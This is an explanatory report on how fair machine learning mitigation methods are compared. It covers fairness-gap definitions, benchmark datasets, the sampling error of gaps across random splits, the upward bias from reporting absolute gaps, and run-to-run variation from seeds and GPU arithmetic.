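# How fair machine learning methods are compared: repeated random splits, tuned baselines and whether reported gains hold up

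## What a comparison of fairness methods involves

A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort new cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Classifiers often make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or approve one group more often. The difference between two groups' error or approval rates is a fairness gap, and a gap of zero means parity. Researchers have developed many procedures, called mitigation methods, for shrinking these gaps. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found 341 publications about them.

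The main evidence for a new method is usually a table of results. Here is an invented one for a classifier that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Each entry is a mean over five runs, plus or minus a standard deviation.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Fairness gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Older method | 83.9 ± 0.4 | 6.5 ± 2.6 |
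| New method | 83.8 ± 0.4 | 5.0 ± 2.2 |

A reader would probably conclude that the new method leaves a smaller gap than the older one at about the same accuracy. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how the researchers produced each number.

Accuracy is the share of cases the classifier gets right. The unconstrained baseline is the same kind of model trained for accuracy alone, with no mitigation method, so its gap shows how much there was to remove. Its name varies between papers. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) calls it "vanilla", and *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) calls it the "naive model". Hort and colleagues found some kind of benchmark comparison in 308 publications, 254 of which included such a baseline.

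The number after the plus-or-minus sign describes how much the runs differed. Suppose the new method's five runs gave gaps of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 points. Their mean is 5, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 20. Dividing that sum by one less than the number of runs and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, √(20/4), or about 2.2. Some papers print the standard error instead, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The same five runs would then appear as 5.0 ± 1.0 and look much steadier. Defrance and colleagues use standard errors in their tables and standard deviations in a figure, so it helps to read the caption.

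### Three definitions of the gap

Write Y = 1 for a person who would in fact repay, Ŷ = 1 for a person the classifier approves, and A for the person's group. Three rates matter for each group g:

- positive rate: PR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g)
- true positive rate: TPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g)
- false positive rate: FPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g)

Demographic parity requires equal positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the last two. A small example, with 200 people in group a and 100 in group b:

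| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 80 | 28 |
| Would not repay | 100 | 60 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 20 | 9 |

The classifier approves 100 of 200 people in group a (50%) and 37 of 100 in group b (37%), so the demographic parity gap is 13 points. The true positive rates are 80% and 70%, so the equal opportunity gap is 10 points. The false positive rates are 20% and 15%.

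A classifier can satisfy some of these definitions while violating others. One that made no mistakes would approve 50% of group a and 40% of group b. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 10 points. One of Hardt and colleagues' main objections to demographic parity is that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. Demographic parity remains the most popular measure, though. Hort and colleagues counted 136 publications that report it as a difference, compared with 91 for equal opportunity and 51 for equalized odds.

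Even one fairness definition can be measured with several formulas. Equalized odds involves two differences, here 10 and 5 points. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, take the larger one, 10. Hort and colleagues add them, which gives 15. Their formula keeps the signs, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. For demographic parity, Defrance and colleagues divide each group's positive rate by the overall rate and report the largest deviation from one, which turns the 13-point gap above into 0.19. Gaps from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

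### Where a method intervenes, and how strongly

Preprocessing methods change the training data. Reweighing, by Kamiran and Calders, gives each training example a weight so that group and outcome are no longer associated in the weighted data.

Inprocessing methods change how a model is trained. Exponentiated gradient, by Agarwal and colleagues, turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems that weight the examples differently, then combines the resulting classifiers.

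Postprocessing methods change a trained model's decisions without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues proposed the standard method, which sets a separate approval threshold for each group, with some randomization where equalized odds requires it. This method requires each person's group membership at decision time.

The models being compared have hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. Many mitigation methods add a fairness-strength parameter, which sets how much accuracy the method gives up for a smaller gap. Its scale differs between methods, and a larger value means more fairness in some and less in others. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) varied one method's parameter from 0 to 1 in steps of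 0.05 and another's from 0 to 300.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026), for example, compares its new method, FairProj, with an unconstrained booster and reweighing on Adult, a census dataset. FairProj is an inprocessing method for boosting, a technique that combines many very simple classifiers. The results are means over ten splits. The unconstrained booster has an accuracy of 0.854 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.185. Reweighing reduces the gap to 0.115 with an accuracy of 0.853. FairProj has an accuracy of 0.811 and a gap of 0.043 at one setting, and an accuracy of 0.804 and a gap of 0.029 at a stricter one.

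A fairness gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy. In the results for Adult, exponentiated gradient has the best fairness result, a gap of 0.000 with no spread, and an accuracy of 0.761, but the classifier very likely answers "no" for everyone. About 24% of the people in Adult have the high income it is supposed to detect, so answering "no" every time would be right about 76% of the time and produce no gap. The German Credit results in the same table fit this reading, with an accuracy of 0.700 and a gap of 0.000 on data where 70% of people belong to the larger class.

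### The usual protocol

Researchers randomly divide a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the training part, choose its settings using the validation part, and report results on the test part. One such division is called a split. A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, determines which rows go into each part. In many models, it also determines the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data.

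1. Draw a split, for instance 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test. Which people does the model learn from, and which does it meet only at the end?
2. Train every configuration of every method, baseline included, on the training part. What can each method do at each setting?
3. Choose one configuration per method by its validation results. Which setting would somebody have picked without knowing the final answers? (With accuracy and fairness both at stake, this takes a selection rule.)
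4. Score the chosen configuration once on the test part. How well does it work on people who had no influence on the choice?
5. Repeat everything with new splits. How much of the result came from which rows happened to land where?
6. Average over the splits and compare. Is the difference between the methods large next to the variation within each of them?

The number of models to train grows quickly. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) tuned logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, over three kinds of regularization (a penalty on complex models) and four learning rates, giving 12 configurations. Trying each at five fairness strengths would make 60, and repeating this over ten splits would mean training 600 models for one method on one dataset. Computing time is presumably why *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports ten seeds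 for two small datasets but five for a much larger one.

Schelter and colleagues designed their software to keep steps 3 and 4 separate. The user chooses a model by its validation results and never has direct access to the test data. They separated the steps because a deployed model is applied to people whose outcomes aren't yet known, so choosing a setting by its test results relies on information that a real user wouldn't have. They had found this fault in the benchmark by Friedler and colleagues, whose hyperparameter search returned the candidate with the best test result.

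Published comparisons are looser than the six steps. Of the 324 publications with experiments that Hort and colleagues examined, 143 give the number of runs, most often ten (54) or five (42). Only 36 used a validation part. This count probably understates how often researchers tuned properly, because the survey left out splits they made beforehand to tune the underlying classifier. Some papers also avoid the choice in step 3. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, for example, has only training and test parts and reports a separate row for each of two strengths.

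### The datasets and their sizes

Most of the evidence on tabular data comes from a handful of datasets, in which each row describes one person.

| Dataset | Rows | What the classifier predicts | Rows in a 20% test part |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | good or bad credit risk | 200 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 to 6,172 | rearrest within two years | about 1,060 to 1,230 |
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | about 9,800 |
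| American Community Survey (five tasks) | 0.6 to 3.2 million | income, employment, public health insurance, change of address, commuting time | about 124,000 to 647,000 |

The Adult dataset appears in 77% of the publications with experiments that Hort and colleagues examined, COMPAS in 51% and German Credit in 30%. The number of rows varies with how researchers clean the data. COMPAS has 5,278 rows in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, 6,167 in Friedler and colleagues and 6,172 in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026), which also reduces Adult to 45,222 rows.

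*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the American Community Survey tasks, built from US census data, as a larger and more recent alternative to the UCI Adult dataset. It reports 3.2 million rows for the largest task, on employment, while Cruz and Hardt report 2.3 million. The two papers report the same row counts for the other four tasks.

A dataset's row count overstates how much data an equal opportunity gap is based on. The gap depends only on people with a positive outcome, and its precision depends mostly on whichever group has fewer of them. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) lists the group shares and positive rates needed to work this out. In German Credit, 31% of the rows count as women and 65% of those are good risks, which leaves about 40 people in a test part of 200. One changed decision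 among them moves the true positive rate by 2.5 points, more than the 1.5 points that separate the two methods in the invented table. In Adult, the smaller racial group makes up 14% of the rows and 15% of its members have a high income, which leaves about 205 people in a test part of nearly 9,800. The same calculation gives roughly 260 for COMPAS, which has about a ninth as many rows.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documents other faults in the three older datasets in detail. The worst for comparing fairness methods is in German Credit, where one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. Nobody can recover the applicants' sex from it, yet many papers report a gap between men and women on this dataset. Adult dates from 1994. COMPAS, which describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, records who was rearrested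 rather than who reoffended, so its labels partly reflect where the police patrol.

### Four kinds of re-run

When somebody repeats a published comparison, what they learn depends on what they keep fixed.

Rerunning the original code with the original seeds checks whether it produces the published numbers. This requires available code and fixed seeds. Hort and colleagues could find code for 192 of 341 publications. Schelter and colleagues could not directly reproduce the results of Friedler and colleagues, whose code split the data without a fixed seed.

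Running the original code with new seeds or new splits checks whether the ranking of methods stays the same. A paper's results can be reproduced exactly with the original seeds and still fail this check if the new method did better with those seeds by chance.

Reimplementing a method from its published description tests whether the result comes from the method or from details of one program. Studies that do this tend to change other things too. Schelter and colleagues reran some of the earlier benchmark's datasets, classifiers and methods in new software, but they also tuned the baselines and rescaled the input features, which the earlier study had not done. If the results differ, the new code is only one of several possible reasons.

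Researchers can use new data to test how widely a finding applies. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a close copy of Adult that keeps each person's income in dollars, varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, and applied one preprocessing, one inprocessing and one postprocessing method at each threshold. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy far more near $25,000 than near the usual $50,000. The older results on Adult still hold for the $50,000 threshold, which only about a quarter of Americans, and about one woman in nine, exceeded in 1994.

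## Why results are averaged over several random splits

A new random split changes both the people whose data the model is trained on and the people whose data it is tested on. On the smaller datasets, this can change the measured fairness gap by several percentage points even when the method and its settings stay the same. Repeating the experiment over several splits gives a mean and shows how much the results vary from split to split, which a single split can't show.

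The effect of the test people is the easier one to work out, since it takes no retraining.

### The sampling error of a fairness gap

Suppose a finished classifier would approve a share p0 of everyone in group 0 and a share p1 of everyone in group 1. The test part contains only n0 people from the first group and n1 from the second. Each decision counts as 1 or 0, which has a variance of p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent decisions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The groups contain different people, so the errors in the two rates are independent, and their variances add when one rate is subtracted from the other:

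variance of the gap = p0(1 − p0)/n0 + p1(1 − p1)/n1

The square root is the standard error of the gap, or the standard deviation the gap would have over many test parts of the same size. The formula also works for an equal opportunity gap, where p0 and p1 are true positive rates and n0 and n1 count only the people with a positive outcome.

Researchers usually count 310 women and 690 men in the German Credit dataset, as *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) does. A test set of one third then has about 103 women and 230 men. If the classifier approves 70% of each group, the gap between their approval rates has a variance of 0.21/103 + 0.21/230, or 0.00295, and a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. About one split in seven would show a gap of 8 points or more, even though the classifier treats both groups identically. With a test set of one fifth,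 the standard error rises to 7.0 points.

Those counts come from the dataset's faulty sex variable, so grouping applicants by age is sounder, though noisier. Only 190 applicants fall in the younger group (the usual cut-off is 25), and the standard error is 6.4 points when a third of the data is used for testing.

Adult is much larger, but how much that helps depends on the measure. It has 16,192 women, of whom 1,769 have a high income, and 32,650 men, of whom 9,918 do. The rates in this table are illustrative, but they are roughly what an ordinary classifier produces.

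| Measure, on one third of Adult | People it depends on | Assumed rates | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16,281 people | 85% | 0.3 |
| Demographic parity gap | 5,397 women, 10,883 men | 8% and 26% | 0.6 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 590 high-income women, 3,306 high-income men | 60% in both groups | 2.2 |

The equal opportunity gap is about eight times as noisy as the accuracy reported with it. The 590 women account for 85% of the gap's variance, so doubling the number of men would only reduce its standard error from 2.2 to 2.1 points.

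The formula is reliable only when the groups are large enough. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that the demographic parity gap is approximately normally distributed in large samples, so a 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They write the variance using four joint probabilities, but it simplifies to the one above. They use the interval only if the test data contain at least 30 approved and 30 refused people in each group. The 103 women in German Credit barely qualify, with about 31 refusals, and the 62 women in a test set of one-fifth of the data do not.

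For smaller groups, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian calculation. It starts with a flat prior over the four combinations of group and decision, updates it with the observed counts, simulates gaps from the result, and takes the middle 95% of them. Some groups are too small for any method to help. If a classifier refuses half of the population, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it refuses 90% of the population, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the difference to be significant.

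### Why a fair classifier still appears to have a gap

Most papers report the size of the gap and drop its sign. A test set that happens to favor women by five points and one that happens to favor men by five points both count as five, so the errors no longer cancel when the results are averaged. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this makes several common measures of disparity too large on average. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the gaps' absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average gap.

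The size of the bias is easy to find for two groups. If the true gap is zero and the measured gap is normally distributed with standard error s, the average absolute gap is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. On a one-third test part of German Credit that is 4.3 points. The bias fades as the true gap grows:

| True gap (points) | Average reported gap, with a standard error of 5.4 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 |
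| 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 10.9 | 11.0 |

This bias matters for comparisons because it is largest in the top rows, and mitigation methods are meant to produce the small gaps shown there. A method that eliminates a gap of 10.9 points still appears to leave 4.3 points, so the table understates its benefit. Two methods with true gaps of 0 and 2.7 points look almost the same. Results from different papers also aren't comparable if their test parts differ in size, since a perfectly fair classifier would average 5.6 points on a one-fifth test part rather than 4.3.

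For equalized odds, many researchers report the larger of two absolute differences. If both have the same standard error and neither reflects a real gap, the larger one averages 1.13 standard errors.

Averaging over more splits does not remove this bias if the researcher takes the absolute value of the gap on each split first. If the expected absolute gap on each split is 4.3, the average over ten splits also has an expected value of 4.3. Averaging the signed gaps and then dropping the sign mostly avoids this bias, but it can hide unfairness that changes direction between splits. A method that favors women by ten points on half of the splits and men by ten points on the other half would score zero, although every classifier it produced might be unfair. It seems best to report both averages.

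The bias usually gets worse with more groups. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into five to 150 groups, and all six disparity measures they examined came out too high. The variance between groups was the easiest to correct, because its bias equals the average sampling variance of the group rates, which a researcher can estimate and subtract.

Bootstrapping, the usual way to get an interval, needs a further correction because it resamples the test data with replacement. This adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise already there and roughly doubles the variance of each group's rate. In simulations, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance between groups in at most 15% of trials. Correcting for both rounds of noise raised this to between 93% and 99.7%.

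Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on 70% of the Adult dataset and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Separating the test people from the training people

In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty measured how the choice of people in the test set affects results when the models stay the same. They trained twelve logistic regression models on each of two datasets. For COMPAS, they trained on 5,000 people and held out 1,150, from whom they drew 800 bootstrap test sets. For South German Credit, the corrected version of German Credit, they trained on 600 people and held out 400. Eight of the twelve models had postprocessing for equal opportunity or equalized odds.

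The equal opportunity gap varied more than accuracy for every model. In the plain COMPAS model without race as an input, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the gap had one of 4.5. The figures for the corresponding credit model, with age as the group, were 2.1 and 5.9. (Kamp and colleagues print variances, and these are the square roots.)

The formula predicts the COMPAS result closely. Scaling the usual group counts down to 1,150 people gives about 179 white and 362 non-white defendants who were rearrested. With true positive rates near 50%, the standard error is 4.6 points.

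Postprocessing very likely removed most of the gap on the held-out data, but the apparent improvement in stability is probably just a result of ignoring the gap's sign. In the four postprocessed COMPAS models that did not use race as an input, the average gap was between 3.4 and 4.0 points, and its standard deviation fell to between 2.5 and 2.8. Dropping the sign could produce nearly the same numbers without any gain in stability. If the signed gap varied around zero with a standard deviation of 4.5, its absolute value would have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 2.7.

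Kamp and colleagues never changed the training data, so their results leave out that part of a new split's effect. Friedler and colleagues changed both the training and test data in a benchmark, posted in 2018 and published in 2019, that brought the problem to the field's attention. They noted that nobody seemed to have mentioned the variation before. They ran four mitigation methods and several ordinary classifiers on five datasets, using ten random splits with two thirds of the rows for training and one third for testing. Every method got the same ten splits, so an unusually easy or difficult test set affects all the methods, and some of this effect cancels out when they are compared.

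The datasets were Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS, and Ricci, which contains promotion exam results for 118 firefighters. A test set made from one third of Ricci has 39 people.

Friedler and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each measure for each method over the ten splits. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and individual methods' results varied greatly from split to split. On the Adult dataset, comparing groups by sex, they thought a method by Zafar and colleagues might offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its large standard deviation could make it less attractive. They recommended that papers report results and their stability over "a moderate number of randomized training-test splits", since a single split appeared insufficient.

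They described this as a test of whether a method still works when the training data change slightly. Huang and Vishnoi (2019) interpret it the same way in *Stable and Fair Classification*. They quote the benchmark's standard deviations of 4.1% for Zafar's method with sex as the protected attribute and 2.4% for a method by Kamishima and colleagues with race, and attribute both to unstable training.

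That reading is probably too strong, because the people in the test set changed too. The benchmark measured fairness as a ratio, one group's positive rate divided by the other's. It used only the original training file of Adult and dropped 2,399 incomplete rows, so a test set of one third had about 10,000 people. If a fixed classifier selected 10% of the women and 20% of the men, the ratio of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 2.9 points from test set sampling alone. The actual selection rates may have been different, but the change in test set could plausibly account for a good part of the 4.1 points.

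Huang and Vishnoi also proposed a remedy, a penalty on complex models that limits how much any one training example can affect the result. They report that it reduced the standard deviation for Zafar's method from 4.1% to about 1%, while lowering accuracy by at most 1.5%. The 4.1% figure comes from the earlier benchmark, so differences between the two experiments may explain some of the drop. Their other measure is more convincing because it isolates the effect of the training data. They trained two classifiers on different random training sets and counted how many people in the same test data received different predictions. The expected number fell from 70 without the penalty to 25 with it.

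A later evaluation, *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), was more reassuring. It ran each method ten times on the same dataset, Adult, using two thirds of the data for training, and found most of them "generally stable", with low variance and few outliers. The two evaluations may disagree less than it seems. A standard deviation of two or three points looks small on a chart that runs from 0 to 1 and is small next to the gap of an unconstrained baseline, but it is large compared with the one or two points that often separate the best methods.

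A researcher who has run several splits can estimate roughly how much of the variation comes from training. Suppose ten splits of German Credit give gaps with a standard deviation of 7 points. By the formula, the choice of test people accounts for 5.4 points. Variances add, so the remainder is √(7² − 5.4²), or about 4.4 points. This remainder includes any randomness in the training procedure, and it is only a rough figure because splits of the same dataset share many rows. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the choice of data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters all markedly affected results in machine learning more generally.

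More splits cannot make up for a small dataset. Even if one fixed classifier were tested on all 1,000 applicants in German Credit, the standard error of the gap between women and men would be 3.1 points. Extra splits reduce the random variation from how those applicants are divided, but not from which applicants happen to be in the bank's records.

### A hundred splits

Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested how well mitigation methods work on new data, using far more splits than most papers. They first repeated Zafar and colleagues' COMPAS experiment 100 times with different seeds. Accuracy changed little, but the difference in false positive rates between the groups ranged from 0.1 to 10 points, so a single run could have suggested either near parity or serious unfairness.

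Their main study tested three mitigation methods on nine datasets, applying each method to random forests, which combine many decision trees, with default settings. The methods were reweighing, equalized odds postprocessing and NLinProg, their own postprocessing method, which can target many different fairness definitions. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part once after training on the other nine. They repeated this ten times with new divisions, which makes 100 splits.

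The fairness ratio is the smaller group rate divided by the larger one, so 1 means parity and higher is better. Nine datasets and three methods give 27 results to compare with the unmitigated forest. In the 2020 version of the paper, the ratio rose in 7 of the 27, fell in 14, and stayed the same to two decimal places in 6. On COMPAS, reweighing raised the ratio from 0.82 to 0.91 and reduced accuracy by only one point. On a dataset about crime in American communities, equalized odds postprocessing lowered the ratio from 0.53 to 0.40 and accuracy from 95% to 74%.

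Some of these failures are not failures to generalize. Many of the changes are no larger than the standard deviations reported with them. On five of the nine datasets, the measure was the false omission rate, which is the share of refused people who had a positive outcome. Neither reweighing nor equalized odds postprocessing tries to equalize that rate. That explanation doesn't apply in the same way to NLinProg, which still raised the ratio on only two datasets and had an accuracy of about 50% on three others.

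Agrawal and colleagues also tried partial debiasing, which applies only a fraction α of the correction, from none (α = 0) to all of it (α = 1). In reweighing, this moves each example's weight part of the way from 1 to its full value. In a later version of the paper, partial debiasing did better in 12 of the 27 combinations. A weaker correction may well generalize better because it relies less on noisy estimates from the training data. Some of these wins could also be luck, since there are many partial settings and only one full one.

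The number of splits affected whether methods could be told apart. On the Adult dataset, the estimates for different methods overlapped when cross-validation used few folds or was not repeated. The methods separated clearly only with repeated ten-fold cross-validation, even though the dataset has nearly 50,000 rows.

In a further experiment, they trained models on 10,000 artificial examples and tested them on 30 samples of 1,000. Refitting the models each time added far less variation than drawing new test samples. This fits the calculation for German Credit, in which the small test set produces most of the noise. Results for the mitigated models varied more than those for the unmitigated one, and their variation exceeded the differences between their medians.

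### What the variance formula of Agrawal and colleagues contains

Agrawal and colleagues derived a formula for the noise in a score that combines accuracy and fairness. The score is w times the average loss (a measure of prediction error) plus (1 − w) times a penalty for unfairness. The paper calls this weight λ, but its later version also uses λ for the strength of debiasing, so λ = 0 means "fairness only" in one section and "no debiasing" in another. This report therefore uses w for the weight and α for the strength of debiasing.

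The result is Proposition 1 in the 2020 version and Theorem 1 in the later one. It concerns a fixed model and a test set of m people, a share π of whom belong to group 0. For large m, the score measured on the test set is approximately normally distributed around its true value, with variance V/m, where V is the sum of four parts:

- w²[π·s0² + (1 − π)·s1²]. Here s0² and s1² are the variances of the loss within each group. This is ordinary noise in the accuracy part, and the larger group gets more weight.
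- w²·π(1 − π)(L0 − L1)². L0 and L1 are the groups' average losses. If the model is worse for one group, the overall loss depends on how many of its members happen to be in the test set.
- (1 − w)²[k0²·t0²/π + k1²·t1²/(1 − π)]. Here t0² and t1² are the variances of whatever the fairness measure averages within each group, such as approvals, and k0 and k1 are the amounts by which the penalty changes when a group's average changes. This is the noise in the fairness part.
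- 2w(1 − w)[k0·c0 + k1·c1]. The same people determine both parts of the score, so their errors are related. The covariances c0 and c1 measure this within each group.

Fairness is noisier than accuracy because of the third part, which divides by each group's share and so grows rapidly when one group is small. The first two parts do not grow this way. With w = 0 and a simple signed difference in approval rates as the penalty, k0² and k1² are both 1 and t² is p(1 − p). Dividing by m then gives p0(1 − p0)/(πm) + p1(1 − p1)/((1 − π)m). Since πm is the number of people in group 0, this is again the formula for the sampling error of a gap.

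In the text of the later version, Agrawal and colleagues write that the standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/π. Their formula gives that rate for the variance, so the standard deviation grows as 1/√π. If a group's share π falls to a tenth of its original value, its contribution to the variance becomes ten times as large, but the corresponding standard deviation becomes only about 3.2 times as large. Restoring the original precision then takes about ten times as much test data, not the hundred times implied by the text.

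The theorem is least useful for classifiers close to parity. It requires a smooth penalty that is never negative and equals zero at parity. Such a penalty has zero slope at parity, so k0 and k1 are zero there and the formula leaves out fairness noise that is still present in the data. Most papers report the absolute gap, which isn't smooth at zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it there. The calculation of 0.8 standard errors covers that case.

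Agrawal and colleagues checked the general pattern with simulated training and test sets of 10,000 people each. The standard deviation of the fairness measure rose as they made the groups or the outcomes more unequal in size.

### When one split may be enough

Repeated splits matter less when the test set contains many people from the smaller group. In the smallest of the American Community Survey tasks, a test set with one fifth of the data has about 124,000 people. With two equally large groups and positive rates near 50%, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is 0.3 percentage points, so a two-point difference between methods is unlikely to come from the choice of people in the test set. The training set is about four times as large, so the choice of training sample usually matters less too.

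An estimate of the equal opportunity gap can still be noisy with 124,000 people. If one group made up 5% of them and half of that group had a positive outcome, the gap's standard error would be about 0.9 points. That is precise enough to detect a gap of ten points, but not to rank two methods whose gaps differ by one point.

Before training, a researcher can check whether the test set is large enough by counting the people with a positive outcome in the smaller group. If the true positive rate is around 60% and the other group is much larger, a standard error of half a percentage point requires about 9,600 such people in the test set. A test set containing a third of the Adult dataset has 590 women with a high income, about a sixteenth of that number.

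## Why two training runs on the same split differ

Two researchers can use the same split, code and hyperparameters and still train classifiers with different fairness gaps. A larger test set doesn't remove this difference, because the two classifiers make different decisions about some of the same people.

Some models hardly vary between training runs. Regularized logistic regression has one best solution, and a solver that uses all the training data at every step gets practically the same result each time. Random forests vary more because they pick rows and features at random. Most of the research is about neural networks, whose training combines several kinds of randomness.

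### What still varies

A classifier's decision boundary separates the cases it approves from those it refuses. Training sets a neural network's boundary in many small steps. It starts with random weights, and each step adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's errors on a small batch of training examples. One pass through all the training data is called an epoch.

Many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and the initial weights affect which of them the network reaches. The resulting decision boundaries tend to differ mainly where training examples are scarce.

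The order of the data matters because each step shifts the decision boundary to better fit the current batch. Suppose one training example in six comes from a small group. A batch of 128 then contains about 21 examples from that group on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so some batches shift the boundary much further in the group's favor than others. Researchers usually reshuffle the data before every epoch, and a different seed produces different batches.

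Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Two runs that switch off different units update the weights differently and so end with slightly different decision boundaries.

Parallel arithmetic is the one source of variation that a seed doesn't control. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of operations at once, and their order can change from run to run. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the previous step's weights. *Impacts of floating-point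 non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 ten-epoch training runs of one small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

Researchers can force a GPU to run operations in a fixed order, but only within one type of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

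Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, tried to measure how much GPU arithmetic contributes to the variation between runs. The accuracy of their image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with varying seeds. They concluded that the GPU dominates, since 0.02 is 74% of 0.027. But shares should be calculated from variances, because standard deviations don't add. The GPU then accounts for about 55% of the variance, and the seeds account for a standard deviation of √(0.027² − 0.02²), or 0.018, nearly as large as the GPU's 0.02. These figures are for accuracy. Qian and colleagues (2021) studied fairness gaps across identical runs with fixed seeds.

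### Why a small group's error rate moves more than accuracy

Suppose a test set of 10,000 people includes 500 women with a high income. A second training run produces a slightly stricter classifier. It predicts a low income for 40 of these women and for 40 low-income men, all of whom the first classifier predicted to have a high income. The 40 new errors offset the 40 corrections, so accuracy stays the same, but the true positive rate for women falls by 8 percentage points.

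This kind of exchange is common because training produces a boundary with few errors overall, and a small shift in such a boundary creates about as many errors as it removes. A group's true positive rate counts only errors on that group's positive examples, so errors removed elsewhere can't offset new ones there.

Predictions for small groups also seem to change more often. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict income from California data in the American Community Survey. They recorded whose predicted class changed at least once after epoch 100, by which time accuracy had settled. High-income women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share whose prediction changed was almost twice as high as in any other group.

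Two methods were also used to measure the networks' uncertainty about each person. One left dropout on when making predictions, and the other used a network with random weights. Each made 1,000 predictions per person, and uncertainty was highest for high-income women with both methods.

Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to under-representation. The smallest group was also the least stable in their two other prediction tasks, which supports the explanation. However, they did not vary a group's size alone, so high-income women may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

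### Separating initial weights from data order

Ganesh and colleagues used one seed for the initial weights and another for the data order. They used the same split throughout, with 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Their standard network had a single hidden layer of 64 units and trained for 300 epochs. They ran it 50 times varying both seeds, 50 times varying only the initial weights, and 50 times varying only the data order.

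Their main measure was average odds, the average of the absolute differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Differences of 10 and 5 points, for example, give 7.5 points. After 300 epochs, this gap varied about as much when only the data order changed as when both the data order and the initial weights changed. It varied far less when only the initial weights changed.

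They also tracked the gap after every epoch from 100 to 300 and calculated the correlation between each pair of runs:

| Task and network | Same data order, different initial weights | Same initial weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling in celebrity photographs | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, larger network | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Income, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

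If each run's gap is the sum of a part shared by all runs and an independent part with the same variance in every run, the correlation equals the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Under this assumption, the data order explains about 94% of the variance from epoch to epoch in the income task. The results for equal opportunity and demographic parity were almost the same.

These results provide little evidence about how much dropout makes runs differ, because the code reset the random number generator to the epoch number at the start of every epoch, so all the runs apparently used the same dropout pattern in a given epoch. The networks were also small. For the photographs, the researchers trained only a small network on features extracted by a larger pretrained one. Initial weights may matter more in a large network trained from scratch.

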